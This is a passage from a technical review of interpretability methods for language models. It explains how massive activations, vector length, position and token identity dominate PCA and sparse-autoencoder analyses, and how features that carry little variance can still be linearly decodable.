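Massive activations also affect sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers often use to look for features that PCA misses. A common way to rank an SAE's features by importance is to delete them one at a time and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the top-ranked features rarely reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start, although the most important features ought to. In GPT-2, about 47% of all features had a close match in a second SAE (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), compared with 5.5% of the 50 top-ranked features.

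The reason is that there are many ways to rebuild one dominant direction. The SAEs in these experiments may use at most 64 features per token, with no limit on their strength. An SAE can represent the dominant direction $v$ with one feature that points along it, or with two features

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad v = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2\cos\theta},$$

whose sideways parts cancel. Here $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $v$, so each training run can end up with a different pair. Deleting one member of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. This damages the predictions and puts the feature near the top of the ranking.

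The researchers then subtracted the first component, trained SAEs on the remainder and added the component back to the output. Agreement among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing one component raised agreement from 4% to 86%, and removing 50 gave 84%, so the first component alone was enough to cause the problem. In GPT-2, penalizing activation strength raised agreement from 6.4% to 94.9% without removing anything. This supports the proposed mechanism, because pairs with large sideways parts need stronger activations than a single aligned feature, so the penalty should discourage them. Neither method made SAEs fully reproducible. With the first component removed, agreement across all features was still only 44% to 68%.

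A dominant component also makes explained variance a poor measure of what an SAE has captured. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

After the first component is removed, the remaining variance is still spread across many components. The next 64 together account for about 46% of it in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Pythia-6.9B, so a two-dimensional plot of the remaining activations would omit most of their variation.

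### Vector length

Differences in vector length can dominate the variance even when no vector is massive. Suppose every activation points roughly along a shared direction $m$ and has its own length $r$, so that $x \approx r\,m$. Centring subtracts the average length but leaves the differences, so the variance along $m$ is the variance of $r$, and the first component measures length.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the first component explained 26.1%. None of the activations came from the first token position, and all prompts followed one template,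 so differences in token identity are unlikely to explain this result.

The raw plots did not separate the four kinds of statement, but a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). The study had only 17 underlying cases, and all the coherent statements were specially written controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference. The measurement of length doesn't depend on these labels.

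The combined share of the first two components again peaks in the middle of the network, rising from 59.5% at layer 0 to 94.3% at layer 12, then falling to 74.4% by layer 18 and 52.4% by layer 33. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between the first component and vector length is also above 0.999, even with the first position excluded.

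Vector length also causes a problem when a researcher plots several layers together. Ning and colleagues found that average vector length, excluding the first position, grows gradually with depth and jumps in the last block. Without rescaling, the later layers dominated their PCA, so they scaled all vectors to length 1 before comparing layers.

### Position in the text

Position also produces a smoother pattern across the whole text. To isolate it, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts:

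$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation at position $t$ over all texts, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation of text $c$ over all positions, and the last term is the remainder. In most of the models studied, the position averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, in roughly 8 to 13 dimensions.

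Song and Zhong measured the size of the position part by dividing its largest singular value by that of all the centred activations. Averaged over layers, this ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in the multilingual model BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. Squaring the ratio compares the variances of the two leading components, so position's strongest direction has very roughly 60% to 70% as much variance as the first component in GPT-2, but less than 5% as much in Llama 2. The low values for Llama 2 suggest that the calculation left out the first position, since a massive activation there would have pushed the ratio close to 1.

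Ning and colleagues averaged activations over texts and layers and saw GPT-2's position curve, a kind of helix, in every pair of the first six components. LLaMA-7B showed a tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, and this pattern disappeared in the later components. The difference makes sense because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every embedding and LLaMA does not. Later tokens have more preceding text to draw on, and this alone could make their attention outputs more alike, so LLaMA's tail may not encode position at all.

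The position curve persists through most of the network, although Song and Zhong note that it can collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers. The curve is nearly perpendicular to the differences between texts, with an average cosine of about 0.05 in GPT-2. These differences also add variance, because texts on the same topic form clusters.

A model can represent position clearly even when the first principal component captures little of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests this in eight models by using linear regression to predict the logarithm of position on new text. The regression has an $R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.99 when its input is the full activation, but only 0.17 to 0.26 when its input is the first component alone.

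### Token identity and frequency

The share of variance due to token identity, $\operatorname{tr}(B)/\operatorname{tr}(S)$ in the notation above, is easy to measure. Regress the activations on token identity, with one indicator variable for each vocabulary item. The fitted value for every activation is the mean of its token, so

$$R^2_{\text{token}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i \|x_i-m_{t_i}\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B)}{\operatorname{tr}(S)} .$$

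Rare tokens inflate this $R^2$, because the activation of a token that occurs only once equals that token's mean and counts as perfectly explained. Even if token identity had no effect, $T$ different tokens among $n$ activations would give an expected $R^2$ of $(T-1)/(n-1)$, or about 30% for 3,000 tokens among 10,000 activations. Computing the token means on one set of texts and $R^2$ on another avoids this inflation. Massive activations should also be left out, since otherwise they make up most of the denominator. For a PCA plot, the most useful version is each component's token share, $a_k^\top B a_k/\lambda_k$, where $a_k$ is the component's direction and $\lambda_k$ its variance.

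There is little direct evidence of this kind for large models trained on ordinary text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar regression, with the task, the current token and the model's output scores as predictors. At every depth, the current token made the dominant unique contribution, meaning the part that the other predictors cannot account for. But the transformer is shallow (its middle layers are 2 and 3), so the result may not hold for models with dozens of layers.

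*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) provides indirect evidence for larger models. Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary item alone after a start marker to get a context-free vector for that token. Then, for each of 38,000 prompts, they found the context-free vector nearest to the activation at the last token. At every layer they tested, this vector belonged to the prompt's last token, or to a variant that differed only in capitals or spaces, more than 20% of the time. This was true even for Gemma 2B, which has 256,000 vocabulary items, so chance matches would be extremely rare.

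The result shows that token identity leaves a recognisable trace at every depth, but a token can often be the nearest match without dominating the variance. Suppose all token vectors are equally long and nearly perpendicular, and the contextual part varies equally in 2,000 directions. The largest chance match among 256,000 tokens is then about five standard deviations. The correct token typically exceeds this once its vector's squared length is more than $25/2000$ of the contextual variance, or just over 1%. Real contextual variation is less even, so the actual threshold could be higher.

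Dooms and Wilhelm also tested SAEs with one extra learned vector per token. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction makes its predictions worse, and in Pythia-1.4B the extra vectors reduced this degradation by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. A fixed token vector may therefore describe activations in later layers less well, although the SAEs had received little training. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation, so some apparent token effects may come from short phrases.

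*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also describes one learned subspace of GPT-2 small that mostly groups activations by current token, and another that seems to follow units of meaning that can span several tokens. Models may differ too, since the local clusters described earlier follow token type more in Gemma-2-2B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

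The share of variance explained by token identity depends on the data. It is zero if every recorded token is a full stop, and can be large in a mixed sample of names, numbers, punctuation and code. A claim that token identity dominates is therefore about a particular collection of activations, and a researcher can test it there with a few lines of code.

Token frequency is an example of information that a model represents clearly but not prominently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear regression on the full activation predicts the logarithm of the current token's frequency with an $R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.95 in eight models. A regression on the first component alone never exceeds an $R^2$ of 0.014, and removing that component hardly changes the accuracy of the full regression. In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute value of the first-component coordinate tends to rise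 with frequency (rank correlation of about 0.54), but massive activations probably obscure this trend in a linear fit.

### Spelling and other properties of form

A language model receives "peace" as a single token, without its letters, yet token embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling. In a LessWrong post, MW and JB trained 26 linear probes, one for each possible first letter, on the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of the open model GPT-J. They predicted each token's first letter by choosing the probe whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when they prompted GPT-J for the first letter. They appear to have scored the probes partly on tokens used in training, which may have inflated the probes' accuracy. Other probes detected later letters, word length, capitals and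 leading spaces, with varying success.

This accuracy shows that spelling is linearly readable, but not that it dominates the variance. The 26 probe directions span at most 26 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the variance were equal in every direction, they would contain about 0.6% of it. MW and JB also found that an embedding typically points only very slightly towards the probe for its first letter. The probes work because this slight alignment is consistent across thousands of tokens.

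GPT-J seems to use the first-letter information in its token embeddings. When MW and JB removed an embedding's component along the probe direction for its first letter, the model still named the correct letter for about 94.5% of tokens. When they reversed the component, the error rate rose to 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters in the word. These results suggest that later layers respond to the probe directions, but they don't show how much of the variance in those layers comes from spelling. If similarly spelled tokens group together in a PCA plot, the cause would still need to be checked, because such tokens may also share a meaning, frequency or grammatical role.

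### The token about to come

A model's last step turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. Late activations must therefore differ wherever the predictions differ, even if the current token is the same.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested when this shift happens in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 144 questions about which month comes a given number of months after another. They altered the input by adding the difference between the average activations for two starting months to the starting month's activation, which influenced the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. They altered the prediction by computing the same kind of difference between two predicted answers and adding it at the last token, which influenced the answer mainly in the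 last third.

These experiments measure influence on the output rather than variance. To study the geometry of activations, Haim and McNamee used Wikipedia sequences that all ended in a full stop, so token identity could not explain differences between the activations at that token. The distances between these activations matched the differences between the model's predictions more closely in deeper layers. In the late layers, an activation's direction reflected the prediction, while its length held information about the context that did not determine the prediction.

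*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* uses regression to show a similar trend in a small model. The next-token signal increasingly dominates the later layers and absorbs much of the information about the task and the current token. A plot of late activations can therefore group full stops by the word likely to follow them, and a researcher who controlled only for the current token could mistake those groups for another feature of the context.

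## Evidence that features can be well represented with little variance

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model trained on ordinary text. When one of them has little variance, the model may represent it poorly or hardly use it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by using small networks. They chose the features themselves, trained each network to output all of them, and tested it on new inputs.

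### An easy feature and a hard one

The basic experiment uses a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers. Its input is a list of zeros and ones, and it has two outputs. The easy output is the value of one input, $A$. The hard output says whether the sum of four other inputs is odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2 .$$

The remaining inputs are random and don't affect either answer. The hard feature is difficult to learn because changing any one of its four inputs reverses it, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict it. Lampinen and colleagues built the data so that each feature was 0 and 1 equally often and the two features were statistically independent.

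After training, the networks predicted both features perfectly on new inputs. They computed both outputs from weighted sums of the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer, so a linear function can recover either feature from that layer.

To measure how much of the layer's variance each feature explains, the researchers ran a regression in the opposite direction to a probe, predicting the activations from the feature. Its $R^2$ is the same measure as $R^2_{\text{token}}$, with a feature value in place of the token. They fitted the regression on one set of held-out inputs and computed $R^2$ on another. For a feature that equals 1 in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, it comes to

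$$R^2_f = \frac{p(1-p)\,\|m_1-m_0\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(S)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average activations for the two values.

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5% in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written mainly for neuroscientists. Because both features are balanced, a tenfold difference in variance means that the two class averages are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. The smaller distance is still enough for perfect accuracy, because a linear readout's accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the other variation along its own direction, not on variation in perpendicular directions.

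In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. The hard feature's values separate along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to the fourth component with two easy features, the fifth with three and the sixth with four. The circle in the 50-token example behaves the same way.

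t-SNE plots of the same networks often showed the hard feature better than the leading components did. Among activations that agree on the easy features, the hard feature is one of the largest remaining differences, so near neighbours tend to share its value. With only a few easy features, the points split visibly into separate clusters for the two values. With four, the split would have been hard to spot without labels.

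Keeping only a network's leading components damages the hard feature first. In one network, two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four. Removing the leading components harmed the easy feature first.

### Why the hard feature gets less variance

The networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, while the hard feature takes far longer. A linear readout can recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, because the random weights preserve much of the input. To test whether learning the easy feature first explains the gap in variance, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still came to account for more variance than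 the hard one.

Another possible cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. As a simpler example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It can also check separately for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The two methods produce different intermediate results, and neither set can be converted into the other without error, because each discards information that the other keeps. These intermediate results are necessary for computing the final answer, but some of their variance does not count towards its $R^2$.

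To include this variance, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no value in the regression with 16 indicators, one for each combination of the four inputs. Any function of those inputs is a linear function of the indicators. When networks learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance. When they learned the hard one first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the inputs to the hard feature explained slightly more. Learning order and the variety of possible encodings therefore both seem to contribute to the gap.

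The 16 indicators may overstate how much variance the hard feature explains, though. In an untrained network they already explain more variance than the easy feature does, so some of the variance they explain may be unrelated to computing the answer.

Features also affect one another's variance. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had fully learned that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one. In networks with four features, adding easy features reduced the variance of the hard ones, whereas adding hard features tended to increase the variance of the easy ones.

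A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in half of the inputs with equally difficult ones present in a tenth, and the rare ones explained less variance. They suggest that a network learns common features earlier because more training updates involve them. But part of the difference follows from the formula for $R^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a common feature and 0.09 for a rare one, so a rare feature explains only 36% as much variance even when the average activations with and without the feature are equally far apart.

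### Transformers and reversals

Small transformers gave broadly similar results, with some complications. Lampinen and colleagues trained them on 128 datasets to read 40 letters and report eight features. One feature required a group of letters to match a target exactly, another required all but one letter to match, and the hardest required an odd number of matches. Each transformer had an encoder to process the input and a decoder to write the answers one at a time.

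In the decoder's last layer, simpler features and features that came earlier in the output explained more variance. In the encoder, no single feature explained much variance. Complex features again tended to explain less, but features that involved more letters explained more.

The decoder figures come from a different output position for each feature, so they are not shares of the variance in one set of activations, as they are in the perceptron. They still show that a complex feature can account for a small share of the variance at the position where the network outputs it.

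In another task, which used strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, while the type of the first bracket explained the most in the decoder. With English sentences from a simple grammar, the decoder's activations varied much more with which noun filled a role than with whether that noun was singular or plural. A feature with many values, such as the choice of noun, can occupy many directions, while the average activations for the two values of a feature like singular or plural differ along only one.

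Easier features do not always explain more variance, so a feature's difficulty alone is not enough to predict its place in a PCA ranking. In ResNets, a common type of image network, shape explained the most variance, although the networks had learned colour first. When the researchers added two distracting objects to each image and reduced every feature to two classes, colour and texture explained more than shape. The hard feature also explained slightly more variance in perceptrons trained with both Adam, a popular training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

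### When a language model learned something

The training-order signal in *Fresh in memory* is a similar case in a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, with an invented alias in place of each name. They then asked the model what each alias meant and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. This token and its position are the same in every prompt, so the competing variance cannot come from token identity or position.

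When tested on aliases outside its own training data, a probe distinguished those in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring datasets, especially the early ones.

The researchers also averaged the activations for each dataset and ran PCA on the six averages. The first two components held 82.4% of the variation among the averages, but the plane they span held only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. Differences between the six datasets therefore explain at most about 1.4% of the total variance ($1.13/0.824$). The plane holds much less variance than the leading components of the individual activations, but more than ten times the roughly 0.1% it would hold if the variance were spread evenly over the model's 2,048 dimensions.

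A probe can be accurate even when a feature accounts for such a small share of the variance. If two classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe reaches 90% accuracy when their means are about 2.6 standard deviations apart along its direction. This distance can be short if the activations otherwise vary little along that direction.

Several controls suggest that the signal comes from the order of training. Probes performed at chance on the model before fine-tuning and on a model trained on all six datasets mixed together. In a two-stage version of the experiment, matching the two groups for vector length and other activation statistics made little difference at most token positions. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, a probe could still tell the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy.

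It is less clear whether the model uses this information. After further training, a model that had learned two datasets one after the other could identify which one a new alias came from about 80% of the time. The model's later layers can therefore access the information, but the researchers do not claim that the model ordinarily uses it.

### A new order for the days of the week

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B new relations between familiar words by placing unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a grid or a ring. The prompt listed either words along a random walk on the grid or random pairs of neighbours from the ring, and the model had to predict a neighbour of the latest word. The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and ran PCA on these averages. With enough context, the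 first two components showed the grid or the ring.

The result changed when the words already had a strong order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week and placed them on a new ring. At layer 21, the first two components still showed the days in calendar order, and the new ring appeared in components 3 and 4. With enough context, the model still performed well on the new order. Someone who had plotted only the first two components would have concluded that the prompt had not changed the model's representation of the days.

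In this case the new ring was not far down the list of components, since PCA on seven averages gives at most six and the ring occupied the middle pair. Averaging had also removed the variation among occurrences of the same word. In a PCA of individual activations, that variation could push the ring further down.

The ring in components 3 and 4 could also come from the model's original training if the new order stepped through the week at a constant interval, for example Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on. The model could already have a circle that the days, in their usual order, go around several times per week, and this circle would place them in the new order. A ring that appears only as the context grows would rule this out.

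For the unrelated words, Park and colleagues backed up their plots with a measure that doesn't depend on principal components, called the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2 .$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in the new arrangement and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The energy would also be zero if all words had the same activation, but standardising the activations gave similar, though noisier, results.

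This measure does not require choosing components, but strong directions still dominate it because it sums squared distances over the whole space. In the weekday example, the calendar ring would keep many of the newly linked days far apart, so the energy would stay high even if the new ring were perfectly clear in its own plane.

### Concepts and the output matrix

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for a more general pattern in 17 language models. They used 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or two forms of a verb. For each concept, they computed a direction $v$ by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of the paired words.

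They did not rank directions by the variance of the activations. They used the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item and turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be the principal directions of its rows, in descending order of variance (measured from the origin, without centring). The share of $v$ that lies along $u_i$ is

$$E_i = \frac{(v^\top u_i)^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

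Acharya and colleagues added up these shares, starting with the highest-variance direction, until they reached one half. The score is the fraction of the matrix's variance contained in the directions up to that point. A score near 1 means that the concept lies mainly in low-variance directions. Even a random direction scores well above 0.5, because it is spread evenly over all dimensions and the first half of the dimensions holds most of the variance.

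| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.964 | 0.796 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Average of 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 |

On average, the concepts lie much further down the ranking than random directions. But in the two Llama 3.2 models there is almost no difference, and in OLMoE the concepts lie higher than random directions on this measure.

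Subtracting the activations of paired words could itself produce such a result, because it cancels any strong component that both words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with probe directions and with directions from sparse autoencoders, neither of which involves this subtraction. They report the same tendency, though it can be slight for the probes. On a related score, where more negative values mean more weight in low-variance directions, Qwen2.5-3B's probe directions averaged -0.185 and random directions scored -0.175.

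In the matrix itself, however, the directions for the same concepts lay more in the high-variance part than differences between random pairs of words did. The researchers found these directions by subtracting one word's row from the other's. The researchers suggest that models represent concepts in high-variance directions of the vocabulary, where the concepts strongly affect the next-token scores, but in low-variance directions while processing context.

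Acharya and colleagues also tested where grammatical information lies by training classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from its activation, using only the top tenth or only the bottom tenth of the matrix's directions. On English text, the top tenth gave better accuracy in six of eight models, by between 1.6 and 5.2 percentage points. In the two Qwen 2.5 models, the bottom tenth was better by 1.9 and 1.4 points. On Chinese text, the bottom tenth did better in both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, although the top tenth had done better in Qwen3-4B on English. The researchers could not explain the reversal. The reversal is limited to parts of speech, since the concept directions of the Qwen 2.5 models lie deep in the low-variance part.

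These gaps in accuracy are small even though the two groups of directions differ greatly in variance. The top tenth contained 26% to 40% of the matrix's variance and the bottom tenth only 1.5% to 2.6%. The widest gap was in Llama-3.2-3B, at 62.8% against 57.6%. Classifiers that used all directions reached 78% to 86%, so part-of-speech information is spread over the whole range.

These results do not show where a concept would fall in a PCA of activations, because activations can vary a great deal along a direction in which the rows of the unembedding matrix hardly differ. The study is therefore indirect evidence that PCA plots can miss concepts. Its word pairs also cover only fairly simple concepts.

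### Visible clusters and readable classes

Orzechowska and Baayen tested several grammatical categories in Polish word vectors, both by plotting the vectors with t-SNE and by classifying them with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find directions that separate classes. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

| Category | Groups in the t-SNE plot | Classifier accuracy | Baseline |
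|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | past clearly separate from the rest | 99% | 49% |
| Number | some clear groups, little overlap | 96% | 65% |
| Case | mostly well defined, some overlap | 89% | 28% |
| Gender | many small groups, with overlap | 87% | 38% |
| Aspect | scattered, with heavy overlap | 97% | 60% |

The classifier did better on aspect (whether a verb form is perfective or imperfective) than on case, even though aspect is among the categories with the least visible clusters and case forms much clearer ones. This suggests that visible clusters are a poor guide to how well the vectors represent a category. Case is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it has seven classes and aspect has two, but the classifier also removed a larger share of the baseline errors for aspect (about 92%) than for case (about 85%).

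The methods disagree because they give different weight to other variation. For two classes, discriminant analysis uses the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(m_1-m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which words of the same class vary a lot. t-SNE makes no such correction, so a verb's neighbours in the plot are the words that resemble it most overall, whatever their aspect.

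The clusters in the plot follow other categories, such as tense. Future verbs form the clearest perfective group, and present verbs fall in a mainly imperfective area, because Polish perfective verbs have no true present tense.

### A bias or a real difference in computation?

A feature may account for little variance because the network really does compute it differently, in which case "bias" would be the wrong word. Lampinen and colleagues discuss this objection in their 2025 paper, and their experiments partly support it. The perceptron can copy the easy feature from its input but must compute the hard one from intermediate results, and these results contain some of the missing variance.

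A feature with little variance may also be easier to disturb, and later training may be less likely to use it. In one perceptron, reversing the hard answer took a smaller change to the activations than reversing the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

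They reply that the name makes little difference to someone interpreting the network. A researcher who treats variance as a measure of importance will overlook a feature that the network computes perfectly, whatever the reason for its low variance. This argument is convincing for PCA plots, because the hard feature is missing from the first two components under either description.

The objection also explains only part of the evidence. Training the hard feature first gave it a larger share of the variance, although the finished networks solved the same task equally well. In the transformers, a feature's place in the output order affected its variance even though the feature itself was unchanged. The rescaling argument supports the same conclusion without any training, since two networks can compute the same output from directions of very different size.

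But low variance isn't evidence that a direction is important either. The output of the two-feature perceptron depends on at most two of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer, so the other 62 have no effect on its answers. A researcher who searched that layer's low-variance directions at random would mostly find variation that doesn't affect the output.

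## Removing the token signal before looking

A researcher who knows what variation fills the leading components can often remove it first and run PCA on what remains. The simplest methods leave out a few activations, and the most elaborate ones learn from data which directions to ignore. Each method assumes something about how the unwanted variation enters the activations, and if that assumption is wrong, the method can also remove the structure the researcher is looking for.

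### Outliers, length and leading components

The quickest step is to leave out the first position of every text. Models such as Pythia and Qwen also have massive activations at other positions, so for them it is safer to drop every activation whose norm is many times the median.

Scaling every activation to length 1, $\hat{x}_i = x_i/\|x_i\|$, limits the effect of these outliers on the variance without dropping them. Suppose 1.4% of the activations point in one direction and the rest point evenly in all directions. After scaling, the outliers' direction holds only about 1.4% of the variance, however long the vectors were. Scaled activations are also closer to what the next layer uses, because that layer normalises its input. But scaling shrinks longer activations more, so if one token's vectors are twice as long as another's, its ring in the 50-token example comes out half as wide. Scaling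 also discards whatever the length encodes, such as the context information that Haim and McNamee found in late layers.

Neither step removes token identity. No vector in the 50-token example is unusually long, so the circle would stay in components 50 and 51.

Another option is to subtract the top $K$ principal components from every activation, as Mu and Viswanath did with static word vectors:

$$x_i' = x_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k a_k^\top (x_i-\bar{x}).$$

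Removing the top $K$ components adds nothing to a PCA plot, because the other components don't change and component $K+1$ becomes the first. But it helps methods that use all directions at once, such as UMAP. Without the 49 token directions, the distance between two activations in the example no longer depends on their tokens, so UMAP can link activations with similar angles across tokens. If the researcher removes only ten, a difference in token still adds about 160 to the squared distance on average, while a difference in angle adds at most 4, so UMAP would still draw 50 clusters.

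Choosing $K$ is difficult. The example has a clear drop after component 49, but real spectra seldom have one. The token share of each component, $a_k^\top B a_k/\lambda_k$, is a better guide to whether to remove it than its rank, because a leading component can be the one the researcher wants, as it was when Burns and colleagues looked for a direction representing truth.

### Holding the token fixed

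If every recorded activation comes from the same token, as in *Fresh in memory* and in Haim and McNamee's comparison of full stops, the between-token covariance $B$ is zero. If the 50-token example were restricted to one token, the circle would occupy the first two components.

The method makes no assumption about how token and context combine, but it uses only part of the data. In the example, one token has 200 of the 10,000 activations. By the formula for the accuracy of sample components, the circle's directions would be off by about 18 degrees, compared with less than 3 degrees if all 10,000 could be used. The researcher would also have to repeat the analysis with other tokens to learn whether the finding holds for them.

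The surrounding words can still affect the activation. A template can keep them constant, but the activations may then reflect peculiarities of the template.

### Subtracting each token's mean

To use all the data, a researcher can compute the average activation of each token and subtract it:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - m_{t_i}.$$

This leaves only the within-token covariance $W$. The $\tilde{x}_i$ are also the residuals of the regression that gives $R^2_{\text{token}}$, so the same few lines of code produce both. In the 50-token example, the components become:

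| Components | What varies | Variance of each | Share of total, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | the circle | 0.51 | 9.3% |
| 3–1,000 | noise only | 0.01 | 90.7% |

The first plot now shows a clean ring, although it accounts for less than a tenth of the remaining variance.

Burns and colleagues used a two-token version of this step when they subtracted the average for each answer. Without it, prompts ending in "Yes" and prompts ending in "No" would have formed separate clusters. The researchers also rescaled the features but found this wasn't essential.

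Subtraction works less well when each token has few samples, because every activation contributes to its own token's mean. Rare tokens inflate $R^2_{\text{token}}$ for the same reason. If a token occurs twice, the residuals are plus and minus half the difference between the two activations, so in the example they could lie anywhere inside the circle rather than on it. With ten samples per token, the centre of each token's ring is typically off by about a third of the radius, and with 200 by about 7%. A researcher can drop rare tokens or estimate the means from a larger collection of text.

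The token may also predict the variable without determining it. Subtraction then leaves

$$s(\theta_i) - \mathbb{E}[s(\theta)\mid t_i],$$

which is the departure from what is usual for that token. Take the word "terrible" in film reviews, and suppose that nine in ten of the reviews containing it are negative. In a negative review its residual would be small, and in a positive one it would be large. A plot of the residuals would show how surprising a review's sentiment is for that word rather than the sentiment itself.

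The toy model also assumes that the context adds the same vector to every token. Suppose instead that each of the 50 tokens had its ring in a separate plane. Subtracting each token's mean would centre the rings, but their variance would be spread over 100 directions. The signal variance in each direction would be 0.01, the same as the noise, and no single plot could show all the rings. Holding the token fixed would show one ring at a time.

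### When the token determines the variable

The most serious failure occurs when the variable is a function of the token. The word "Tuesday" always refers to the same day, so its mean activation includes its place on the weekday circle:

$$m_t = \mu_t + s(\theta_t), \qquad x_i - m_{t_i} = \varepsilon_i .$$

When each day of the week has its own token, subtracting the token signal also removes the circle of days from every component. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model has no such structure. The same applies to months, digits and any other set of words with one token per value. Comparing only activations from the same token also fails, because the day no longer varies.

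One way around this is to collect several surface forms of each value, such as "Tuesday", "tuesday" and "Tue", then compute one mean per type of form, averaged over all seven days, and subtract it. Subtracting these form means removes the difference between full names and abbreviations but keeps the day, provided that the days are equally common in each form. Subtracting each token's mean would still delete the day. The form means also leave each token's peculiarities in place. Averaging the forms of each day reduces these peculiarities but requires labels.

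Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each English sentence $x$, they averaged the activations of its translations into six languages. They then removed the sentence's component along that average $T$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x\cdot T}{\|T\|^2}\,T .$$

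Similarity here means that two sets of activations share nearest neighbours. Removing the average over a sentence's different wordings made English sentences much less similar to their English paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Removing the average of an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. The averages therefore hold a good part of a sentence's meaning, even though they include no English text.

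When Acevedo and colleagues removed averages based on meaning, sentences with the same grammatical structure remained about as similar as before. Removing averages based on grammar affected the similarity of paraphrases more, so someone who removes grammar as a nuisance may also lose some of the meaning.

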